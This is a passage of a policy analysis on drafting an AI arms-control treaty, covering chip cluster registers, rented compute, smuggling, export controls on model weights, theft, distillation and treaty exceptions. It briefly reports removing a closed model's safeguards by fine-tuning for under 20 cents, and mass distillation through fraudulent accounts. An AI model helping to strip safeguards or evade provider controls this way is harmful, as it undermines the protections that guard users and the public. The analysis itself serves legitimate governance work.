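
Article V of the draft gives parties 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to gather all covered clusters into declared facilities. They must also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the rule. Owners may keep smaller groups of chips elsewhere, but may not rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't write chips off and still keep them.

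The ban on splitting clusters depends on the owner's purpose, and an owner can usually find a commercial reason for moving equipment. The ban also misses clusters split before the treaty takes effect. A company could divide 1,000 H100s among 63 offices a month beforehand, and its government would have no covered cluster to declare. To prevent this, the parties could base the register on sales records showing which chips each owner held on a date well before signing, and require the owner to account for every chip.

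The rule on transfers is too broad. Parties must give 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips" and wait for approval. The draft counts graphics processors as AI chips, so, read literally, the rule would require a shop to get approval before selling a gaming card. The notes to the draft mention monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent, and the article itself should include that threshold.

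Sales of chips between parties have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines need the consensus of an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The rules for machines are stricter because chips typically last only a few years, while a country that built a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep making them. Sales of either chips or machines to countries outside the treaty have a presumption of denial. This is softer than the bans on trade with non-parties in the chemical and ozone treaties, because the technical body can approve a sale in a special case. The draft does not specify what would justify an approval.

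### Renting instead of buying

A country outside the treaty could still rent chips located in a member country, because renting is neither a sale nor, in the ordinary sense of the word, a transfer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the chips would be in declared facilities, where inspectors would notice a prohibited run.

That answer covers one large run in one declared data centre, but not a customer that rents 16 chips from each of ten small providers, none of which has to declare anything. Rented chips, like imported ones, could also free a country's own uninspected chips for a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues say the parties could bar non-parties from remote access altogether, but left this out of the text.

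American export controls had the same gap for years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a company providing computing capacity was not shipping or transmitting anything to the user. Chinese companies used this gap. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought the chips in a deal worth about $100 million, only after finding its Chinese customer.

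Congress first tried to give BIS express power to control remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have done this, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the bill also needed Senate approval. In June two members of the House introduced a milder Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, the system would depend on the providers that are least likely to be the problem.

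BIS then issued its November rule on rented computing without a new law. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for a company based in China or certain other countries. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS adds together the performance of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, a test much like the last phrase of the treaty draft's definition.

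Under the rule, a supplier that is aware of a high probability of a forbidden use counts as knowing of it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is also presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train models for a restricted company. According to National Law Review, it can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts renting them to such a company. Providers that already rent chips to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

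For a treaty like the MIRI draft, the American threshold would be far too high. A company that rented 750 H100s, just under the threshold, would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 16 days. BIS also counts by data centre, so if a company rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, its position depends on whether sites joined only by the customer count as "linked". Even if they do, each provider would have to know about the others. Ansari finds the same weakness in customer checks generally, since a customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several. Ansari describes one proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Providers already hold these figures for billing, but nobody adds them up across companies.

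The American rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had itself called for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate rentals. Congress may settle the question. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, including an AI Overwatch Act with provisions on remote access. None of the three had yet become law.

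A treaty could deal with clusters and rentals together:

> 1. A covered cluster is a group of chips whose combined computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, if the chips share a site, have links that add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or contribute to the same training run, however they exchange data.
> 2. Giving a person use of chips, directly or through an intermediary, is a transfer of those chips if that person and its affiliates could then use more than 16 H100-equivalents in total from all providers.
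> 3. A provider that cannot establish who will use the chips, and for whom, shall refuse access above that amount.

The second paragraph would extend the presumption of denial to computing rented to non-parties. It would work only if providers reported their customers to a common register. Companies would dislike this because the register would show how much computing each of them uses. Recording only names and totals could limit the harm.

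### Smuggling through intermediaries

Smugglers often rely on wording that requires a seller to check only the first buyer. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said others in the network bought chips through intermediaries who claimed the customers were in the United States or in unrestricted countries. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

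Reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Senator Mike Rounds's office, as reported in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rounds was promoting his own bill, so he had reason to stress the problem. At the treaty draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $100 million would buy 3,200 of them, or 200 groups at the draft's limit. The bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information.

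Another of the bills Eastland describes, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to carry a means of tracking their location or inventory. Nvidia and other companies had called this untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to install software that can report where its chips are. A stronger method, which Rahman discusses, is to send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 km of the sender. An owner could disconnect the chip, so a treaty should treat any chip that stops replying as missing until the owner produces it.

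### Where hardware rules stop working

Rules on new chips are easier to enforce than rules on chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, that million would fill more than 60,000 groups of 16. Less is also known about where the chips are. Epoch has matched only 15 per cent of them to specific facilities, although it looked only for large facilities.

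Satellites can find most data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw at least around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program examining satellite images recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The study was small and intelligence agencies may do better, but it did not involve owners who were trying to hide their facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a government hiding a facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

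Most proposed thresholds for monitoring or licensing are far below the cluster size that satellites can detect. *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would license clusters by their speed. The table converts each threshold into a number of H100s and shows how long a cluster of that size would take to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 8-bit precision and half speed.

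| Rule or proposal | Line | H100s, roughly | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 100 | 4 months |
| US rule on rented computing | 12 million units | 760 | 15 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 1,000 | 12 days |
| Revoked US executive order | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | 100,000 | 3 hours |

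Only the executive order's threshold is high enough for inspectors to rely on satellites to find the clusters it covers, but a cluster of that size could train a banned model in an afternoon. For clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100s, a treaty depends on declarations, sales records, informants and the right to enter buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips because few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and the draft would halt production wherever this isn't possible. The stock of unregistered chips would then stop growing and gradually wear out.

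Meanwhile, each remaining chip would become more useful as training grew more efficient. If the compute needed for training fell to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after the second to stay equally strict. After three years it would be less than a single H100, which a few gaming graphics cards can match. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Without the draft's restrictions on research into more efficient training, its hardware limit would become unenforceable before many of the unregistered chips had worn out.

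## Control model weights and other things that can be copied

A company that gives away a copy of a model's weights still has the weights, so inspectors can't detect the transfer by counting what is left, as they might with warheads. The company also can't recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the file publicly. Meta asked websites to take it down but could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

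An agreement that bans training above a compute limit still has to deal with the weights of restricted models, because some of these models will predate the agreement and others may have official permission. Negotiators have dealt before with things that can be copied, mainly blueprints and technical know-how. But a bomb design is useless without fissile material such as plutonium, whereas model weights need only computers to run on.

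Running the largest models still takes a lot of computers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At half a byte each, the weights take up 1,400 GB, more than the combined memory of sixteen H100 chips. A group of AI chips that held the whole model would therefore be a covered cluster under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But many useful models fit on a single chip, and hardware rules do little to stop people from running those.

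### Information in treaties and export lists

The Irish resolution banned passing on information, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers information only through the word "assist". Publishing a bomb design doesn't assist anyone in particular, so governments relied on secrecy laws to prevent it. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had worked most of it out from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

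The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was more explicit. In Agreed Statement G, the two superpowers promised not to give other states "technical descriptions or blue prints specially worked out" for building the systems that the treaty limited. The words "specially worked out" left ordinary radar research unrestricted. But the statement covered only transfers to states and did not mention publication. The two governments had little need for a rule on publication because they kept their missile defences secret. Private AI developers often want to publish, so an agreement on model weights has more need for one.

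Export control lists cover information in more detail. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, lists "technology" alongside equipment, defining it as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also controls technology related to the goods on its lists. An engineer may therefore need a licence to email a drawing abroad or train a foreign customer's staff.

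Both groups exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Under the Wassenaar definition, technology or software is in the public domain once someone has released it without restrictions on sharing it further. The exemption protects science, and there is little point in controlling what everyone already has. But for model weights, it means a developer needs a licence to send the file to one foreign customer but not to post it publicly.

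A government could reply that the exemption covers only what is already public, so the first publisher still needs a licence. The Dutch government took this view in 2012 under EU export rules, which contain the same two exemptions, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on making bird flu spread between ferrets. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside two years later without settling the question. A treaty should state whether first publication needs a licence.

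By 1997, American controls on encryption covered code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them there. Woodward and Rogoyski count these controls as a failure and see the same problem in open-weight models. The comparison is only partly fair, since a good mathematician in any country could write encryption software, while few companies can train a frontier model. Controls on weights therefore have a better chance of working until the first copy leaks.

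### The American rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the first export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials were to refuse applications by default. The bureau argued that a terrorist group with the weights could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that once the weights had been diverted, it would be difficult to stop them from spreading. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store weights in most other countries if the facility met security standards.

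The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes versions that are fine-tuned or quantized (stored at lower precision to save space). Without those words, an exporter could have quantized the weights, changing almost every number in the file, and claimed it was a different model.

BIS left out published weights. It said that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that for now the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It also placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

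Two further exclusions would have weakened the rule over time. A developer could take a published model, add up to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of its own training, and export the result without a licence. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model on "widely used benchmarks". That threshold could rise each time someone published a stronger model, so a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by releasing its own weights.

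BIS had a sensible reason for the second exclusion, since it is pointless to control a model when anyone can download a better one. But an average over general benchmarks can hide a large difference in one dangerous ability. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in browser software. The model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best closed models did so on an average of about 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get that performance, but someone who stole the weights could. A treaty should require the parties to test a model for the abilities they fear and then vote before exempting it from controls, rather than let the threshold rise automatically.

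Nobody found out how the rule would have worked, because in May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). But in late August the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still contained the entry for weights. If a treaty had only required countries to have such a law, the United States could have claimed to comply throughout without enforcing it.

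### The letters of June 2026

The next American attempt dealt with one company, the AI developer Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, according to the Miami Herald. The company offered a more specialised model, Mythos 5, only to approved institutions.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other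 countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for all customers. The government then retreated in two steps:

- On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter appears in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
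- On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

The order used the same verbs as the January 2025 rule, but with a much wider effect. BIS said in 2025 that it was placing no new restrictions on use through an API, but in 2026 the government used "export" and "transfer" to stop foreigners from using models whose weights stayed on the company's servers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers considered this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. If a treaty banned the "transfer" of a model without defining the word, one party could accuse another of a breach just because a company there ran a chatbot with foreign customers.

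The order also based access on nationality, which an AI company usually doesn't know. A treaty should require a provider to find out only what it can reasonably learn, such as who pays for an account and how heavily they use it. The treaty should also require published criteria, because other governments are unlikely to trust a control that one official can impose by letter and lift 18 days later. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to.

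### Theft and the duty to secure

A ban on transfers does not cover a developer that guards its weights badly. The nearest precedent is the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Its parties must protect nuclear material to set levels, the strictest of which apply to dangerous amounts, such as two kilograms of plutonium. They must also make theft a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material.

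At first the convention's protection levels applied only to material in international transport. In 2005 the parties agreed to an amendment extending protection to material used or stored within a country, but it took effect only in 2016. Drafters of a weights clause should begin with storage, because developers keep weights on servers and seldom need to send them anywhere. They also need to replace the duty to recover stolen material, since returning a stolen file doesn't remove the thief's copies. Prompt warning matters more, because the other parties can then look for the file and stop companies from hosting it.

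The treaty could borrow its security standard from RAND, an American research institute, which in 2024 described five levels of security for model weights. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the best-equipped intelligence services. RAND thought the highest level could not be achieved at the time, so a treaty that required it immediately would put every party in breach.

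The most capable thief of a party's model weights may be another party to the treaty. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise was political, not legally binding, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. It also did not cover spying for national security, so an army that stole weights for its own use could have claimed to be complying. A treaty can close that gap by forbidding parties to acquire restricted weights by any means, as Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons with the words "otherwise acquire".

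### Distillation across borders

A foreign developer that distils a model doesn't need to steal its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models by exchanging more than 16 million messages with them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 messages per account, so a limit on each account would probably not have caught the activity. The United States made accusations of distillation in September 2026, which China denied.

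Even if the accusations are true, it is hard to say which ordinary treaty promise the conduct would break. No one transferred any weights, and the American company did not knowingly help anyone, so the conduct would not count as transfer or assistance. Breaking a company's terms of service is a matter between the company and its customer. Rules that count a student model's compute more heavily help only if someone knows where its training data came from.

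Neither the provider nor the accused developer can prove its case alone, because the provider's records show who asked the questions, but only the developer's training data show what it did with the answers. The provider also has a commercial reason to accuse a rival. Inspectors would need to compare both sets of records, and the parties would have to agree to that before a dispute arose.

A ban on all training on another model's answers would go too far, because it would cover ordinary web pages that contain such answers, and the leading companies could use it to keep out competitors. It makes more sense to forbid only training on answers that someone gathered from a restricted model by evading the provider's controls.

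### Wording for a weights clause

The pieces fit together as follows:

> 1. Restricted weights are the weights of a restricted model, in whole or in part and at any precision, and any derivative. A derivative is a set of weights made by altering, compressing, merging or further training them, or a file from which someone could reconstruct them.
> 2. To transfer weights is to give another person a copy, or the means to make one, even if the giver keeps the original. To publish weights is to transfer them to everyone.
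> 3. A person who can use a model but cannot copy its weights has access to it. Giving access is not a transfer.
> 4. Each party undertakes not to transfer restricted weights or acquire them by any means, including theft, and shall prohibit and prevent such acts by anyone under its jurisdiction or control.
> 5. No exemption for public information or research applies to restricted weights. If they become public in breach of this article, each party shall prohibit hosting them or selling access to them.
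> 6. Each party shall ensure that anyone who lawfully holds restricted weights protects them to the standard in the annex, records every copy, and reports a loss to the parties within 72 hours.
> 7. Each party shall prohibit developers from training a model on answers if they know, or have good reason to suspect, that someone collected the answers from a restricted model by evading the provider's controls. Providers shall take reasonable steps to detect such collection.

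The words "at any precision" cover cases like one in January 2024, when an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of one of the French developer's models. The last part of the first paragraph covers a trick that researchers used openly in 2023. They had built a model called Vicuna on Meta's LLaMA, and Meta's licence did not let them distribute its weights. They instead published only the differences between the two models' weights, which anyone who already had LLaMA could add to its weights to get Vicuna.

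The definition of a derivative is probably too wide, because it covers a harmless translation tool cut out of a restricted model. The treaty's technical body could release such models from the controls after testing them. A student model trained by distillation contains none of the teacher's weights, so it isn't a derivative, and the last paragraph of the clause deals with it separately.

"The means to make one" covers a password that lets its holder download the file and hosting that lets a foreign company's technicians copy it.

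The table compares the clause with the American rule of January 2025, as it would have applied had the government enforced it.

| Event | American rule | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sells closed weights to a company in Brazil | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal | Forbidden |
| It publishes the same weights | Allowed | Forbidden |
| It copies them to its own secure servers in Ireland | Allowed under an exception | Allowed, if it records the copy |
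| A thief posts them online, and a foreign cloud company sells access | Arguably allowed once they are public | Forbidden |
| A developer leaves its servers at home poorly guarded | Not covered | Its government must make it meet the standard |
| A foreign customer asks the model questions | Allowed | Allowed |
| A foreign developer trains on answers gathered through false accounts | Not covered | Forbidden |

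The fifth paragraph of the clause prevents a thief from making a stolen model lawful by posting it online. The paragraph can keep established companies from building products on the model, but it can't remove copies from private computers, and a government would waste its time prosecuting everyone who had downloaded one. The clause wouldn't restrict papers that explain how a model works, since they contain no weights.

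American courts may rule against the ban on publication. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about encryption, that the constitution protects computer source code as speech. The argument for protecting weights is weaker, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read a trillion weights. But the question is unsettled, and the United States could not cite its constitution to excuse a breach of the treaty, so it would have to resolve the question before ratifying.

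### The argument over open release

Open weights have advantages. Researchers can examine and retrain a model, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and a country without large computers can adapt it to its own languages. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips needed for AI.

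Gomes also argues that restrictions can make things worse by pushing people away from monitored services and towards local copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips. His best evidence is that smuggling did follow American controls. His weaker evidence is a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey shows that office workers ignore rules about chatbots, but not that a ban on publishing the most powerful weights would send anyone to a more dangerous model, since the ban would also reduce the number of such models on offer. Gomes limits his claim to restrictions that come without a supervised alternative.

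Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed them from an OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. A treaty should therefore make providers test the versions that customers create. The provider can still cancel a customer's version, which it couldn't do if the customer had downloaded the model's weights.

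Advocates of open weights gained a better argument in June 2026, when customers in allied countries lost a working product overnight. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. If governments expect to lose access to closed models, they will want copies that nobody can take away.

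A treaty could offer a bargain like the one in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that gave up restricted weights would get a right to use the models through an interface, and no party could cut them off without notice and a published reason. The parties could also keep sealed copies in several countries so that no single government could switch a model off everywhere, though each extra copy would give thieves another target.

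Neither leading power seems ready to ban publication. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and the voluntary framework under which the White House reviews new models leaves open-weight ones out, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The parties might more easily accept a narrower rule that lets a developer publish a restricted model after inspectors have tested it with its safeguards removed and found none of the abilities listed in an annex. The tests would have to include fine-tuning for dangerous tasks, because anyone who downloaded the model could do the same.

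## Confine exceptions and require complete declarations

A government can hide forbidden work inside activity that a treaty permits. It can claim that the work falls under an exception, or show inspectors most of a programme and leave out the rest. Drafters of an AI agreement will face the first problem as soon as a defence ministry or a drug company asks to exceed the compute limit.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

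Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises non-nuclear parties the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". Because Articles I and II bar those parties from having any nuclear explosives, a nuclear-weapon state would carry out the explosion for them under international observation and keep control of the device throughout.

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from learning about weapons through their own peaceful explosions. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit weapon tests to 150 kilotons, they left peaceful explosions to a later agreement, so either could have tested a larger warhead and declared it an excavation project. In 1976 they signed a second treaty, which applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion, required details of every project in advance and admitted observers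 to the largest ones.

No non-nuclear party ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States gave up on such explosions in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union set off the last of its more than one hundred in 1988. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would ban them. In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

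### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Non-nuclear parties sign safeguards agreements based on a 1972 IAEA model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Its first paragraph requires a state to accept safeguards on nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine's reactor is military, but the treaty allows it because it is not an explosive. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) explains that the committee drafting the model therefore wrote paragraph 14, which lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use.

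A state could withdraw uranium for a submarine and put it in a bomb instead. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, and outside experts estimate that the reactor of an American attack submarine holds several hundred kilograms.

Paragraph 14 requires the state to notify the IAEA, to promise not to use the material in explosives, and to keep the agency informed of the total quantity. The state and the agency must also agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. But the IAEA's consent "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so the agency cannot ask whether a submarine needs that much fuel. The paragraph does not define where the military activity begins. A state could argue that it begins at the enrichment plant, and try to close the plant to inspectors.

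No country had used the exemption by 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced that Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines under their AUKUS partnership. In 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to negotiate an arrangement. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the submarines, and will receive the reactors as welded units that never need refuelling. Inspectors could count the units before installation and after removal.

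These are good conditions, but Australia volunteered them and paragraph 14 does not require them. Brazil is building a nuclear submarine and enriches its own uranium. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned naval reactors. If the Australian arrangement relies on trust in Australia, it will be a poor precedent for the next applicant. The arrangement should state that the exemption begins only when fuel enters a named vessel and ends when the fuel leaves it. Enrichment, fuel production and storage would then stay under safeguards, and the number of vessels would limit the amount of exempt material.

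### Drugs for the police

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" implies that police may use chemicals for something besides riot control, but the convention does not specify what. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing a drug related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. The forces overpowered the militants, but more than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the drug.

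Other governments feared that a state could develop and stockpile such drugs for war and call them police equipment. In response, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It declares the aerosolised use of these drugs "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that a safe dose is hard to deliver through the air, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently and police need the drug to work fast.

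Switzerland's ambassador counted more than 50 sponsors for the decision (Walker-Nederkoorn 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*), and it passed by 85 votes to 10 (Lokmat Times 2021, *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*). Russia had argued the year before that the change needed a formal amendment, according to slides by Dando (2020). An amendment fails if a single party votes against it at the amendment conference, so the sponsors had good reason to avoid one. But because they did not amend the treaty, a state in the minority can deny that the other parties' interpretation binds it. The decision also does not cover drugs that police inject or fire in darts.

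Quantity matters even for tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lets police have but bans as a method of warfare. In November 2026, Britain told the parties that a Ukrainian national investigation had found Russian forces using riot control agents on the battlefield (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). A government must declare which riot control agents it holds but not how much of each, so its declaration doesn't show whether it has enough for a police force or an army.

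### Exceptions for AI

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both leave out defence. The act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that also sells its system to hospitals must comply for that use. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" without that limit, and it lets parties exempt activities related to protecting their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. Both texts also exempt most research on unreleased systems.

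These exclusions are understandable in laws about product safety and human rights, but they would ruin an agreement on training, because every model is unreleased research during training. A government could also exempt a whole data centre by giving its owner a defence contract.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no general exclusion for defence. It lets the technical body adapt its inspections to each site, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive ones. This is a sensible compromise, provided governments cannot call every data centre sensitive. The parties could prevent this by capping the share of a country's computing capacity that counts as sensitive.

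The draft's civilian exceptions, which include safety testing as well as medicine and self-driving vehicles, are looser. The technical body can extend them to anything else that its head considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. It must oversee runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the draft sets no higher limit for them. Each named purpose could also hide different work:

- A driving system could be a general model with a steering module. Developers have already experimented with driving systems built on large language models, so the exception should restrict the training data to camera images, sensor readings and vehicle controls.
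- ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took just over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so biologists would need this exception. But a model that designs a medicine may also help design a toxin, and a medical purpose should not excuse it from tests for that ability.
- Safety researchers may want to train a dangerous model in order to study it. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness because it allows work for "protective" purposes. In 2001 journalists revealed that the United States had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, which officials called defensive. An AI agreement should let safety researchers test and modify existing models, but not train more powerful ones.

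An exception should specify the permitted purpose, limit the quantity, require advance notice and keep inspectors involved while the activity continues.

| Exception | Named purpose | Quantity limit | Prior notice | Continued inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful explosions, 1976 treaty | Yes | Yes, 150 kilotons each | Yes | Only for the largest projects |
| Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 | No, any permitted military use | No, but the state reports the total | Yes | No |
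| Law enforcement in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, but undefined | Amounts must fit the purpose | Riot control agents only | No |
| Defence in the EU AI Act | Yes, but broad | No | No | No |
| Civilian runs above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

A clause that passes all four might read:

> 1. A training run may exceed the limit only for a purpose listed in the annex, and only up to the amount of compute the annex sets for that purpose.
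> 2. At least 60 days before the run, the responsible party shall notify the other parties of the run's purpose, site, developer, planned compute and data sources.
> 3. Inspectors shall have access before, during and after the run. At a military site, the party may cover what inspectors do not need to see but may not refuse them entry.
> 4. The exception ends if anyone uses the model for another purpose, or if the model shows an ability listed in the annex. The party shall then stop all use of the model and seal its weights.

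The annex should not list defence as an exception. If one army is allowed to exceed the limit, its rivals will assume that it has and will want to do the same. Armies could still train models below the limit, though a general may reasonably object that this is not enough.

### Correct and complete declarations

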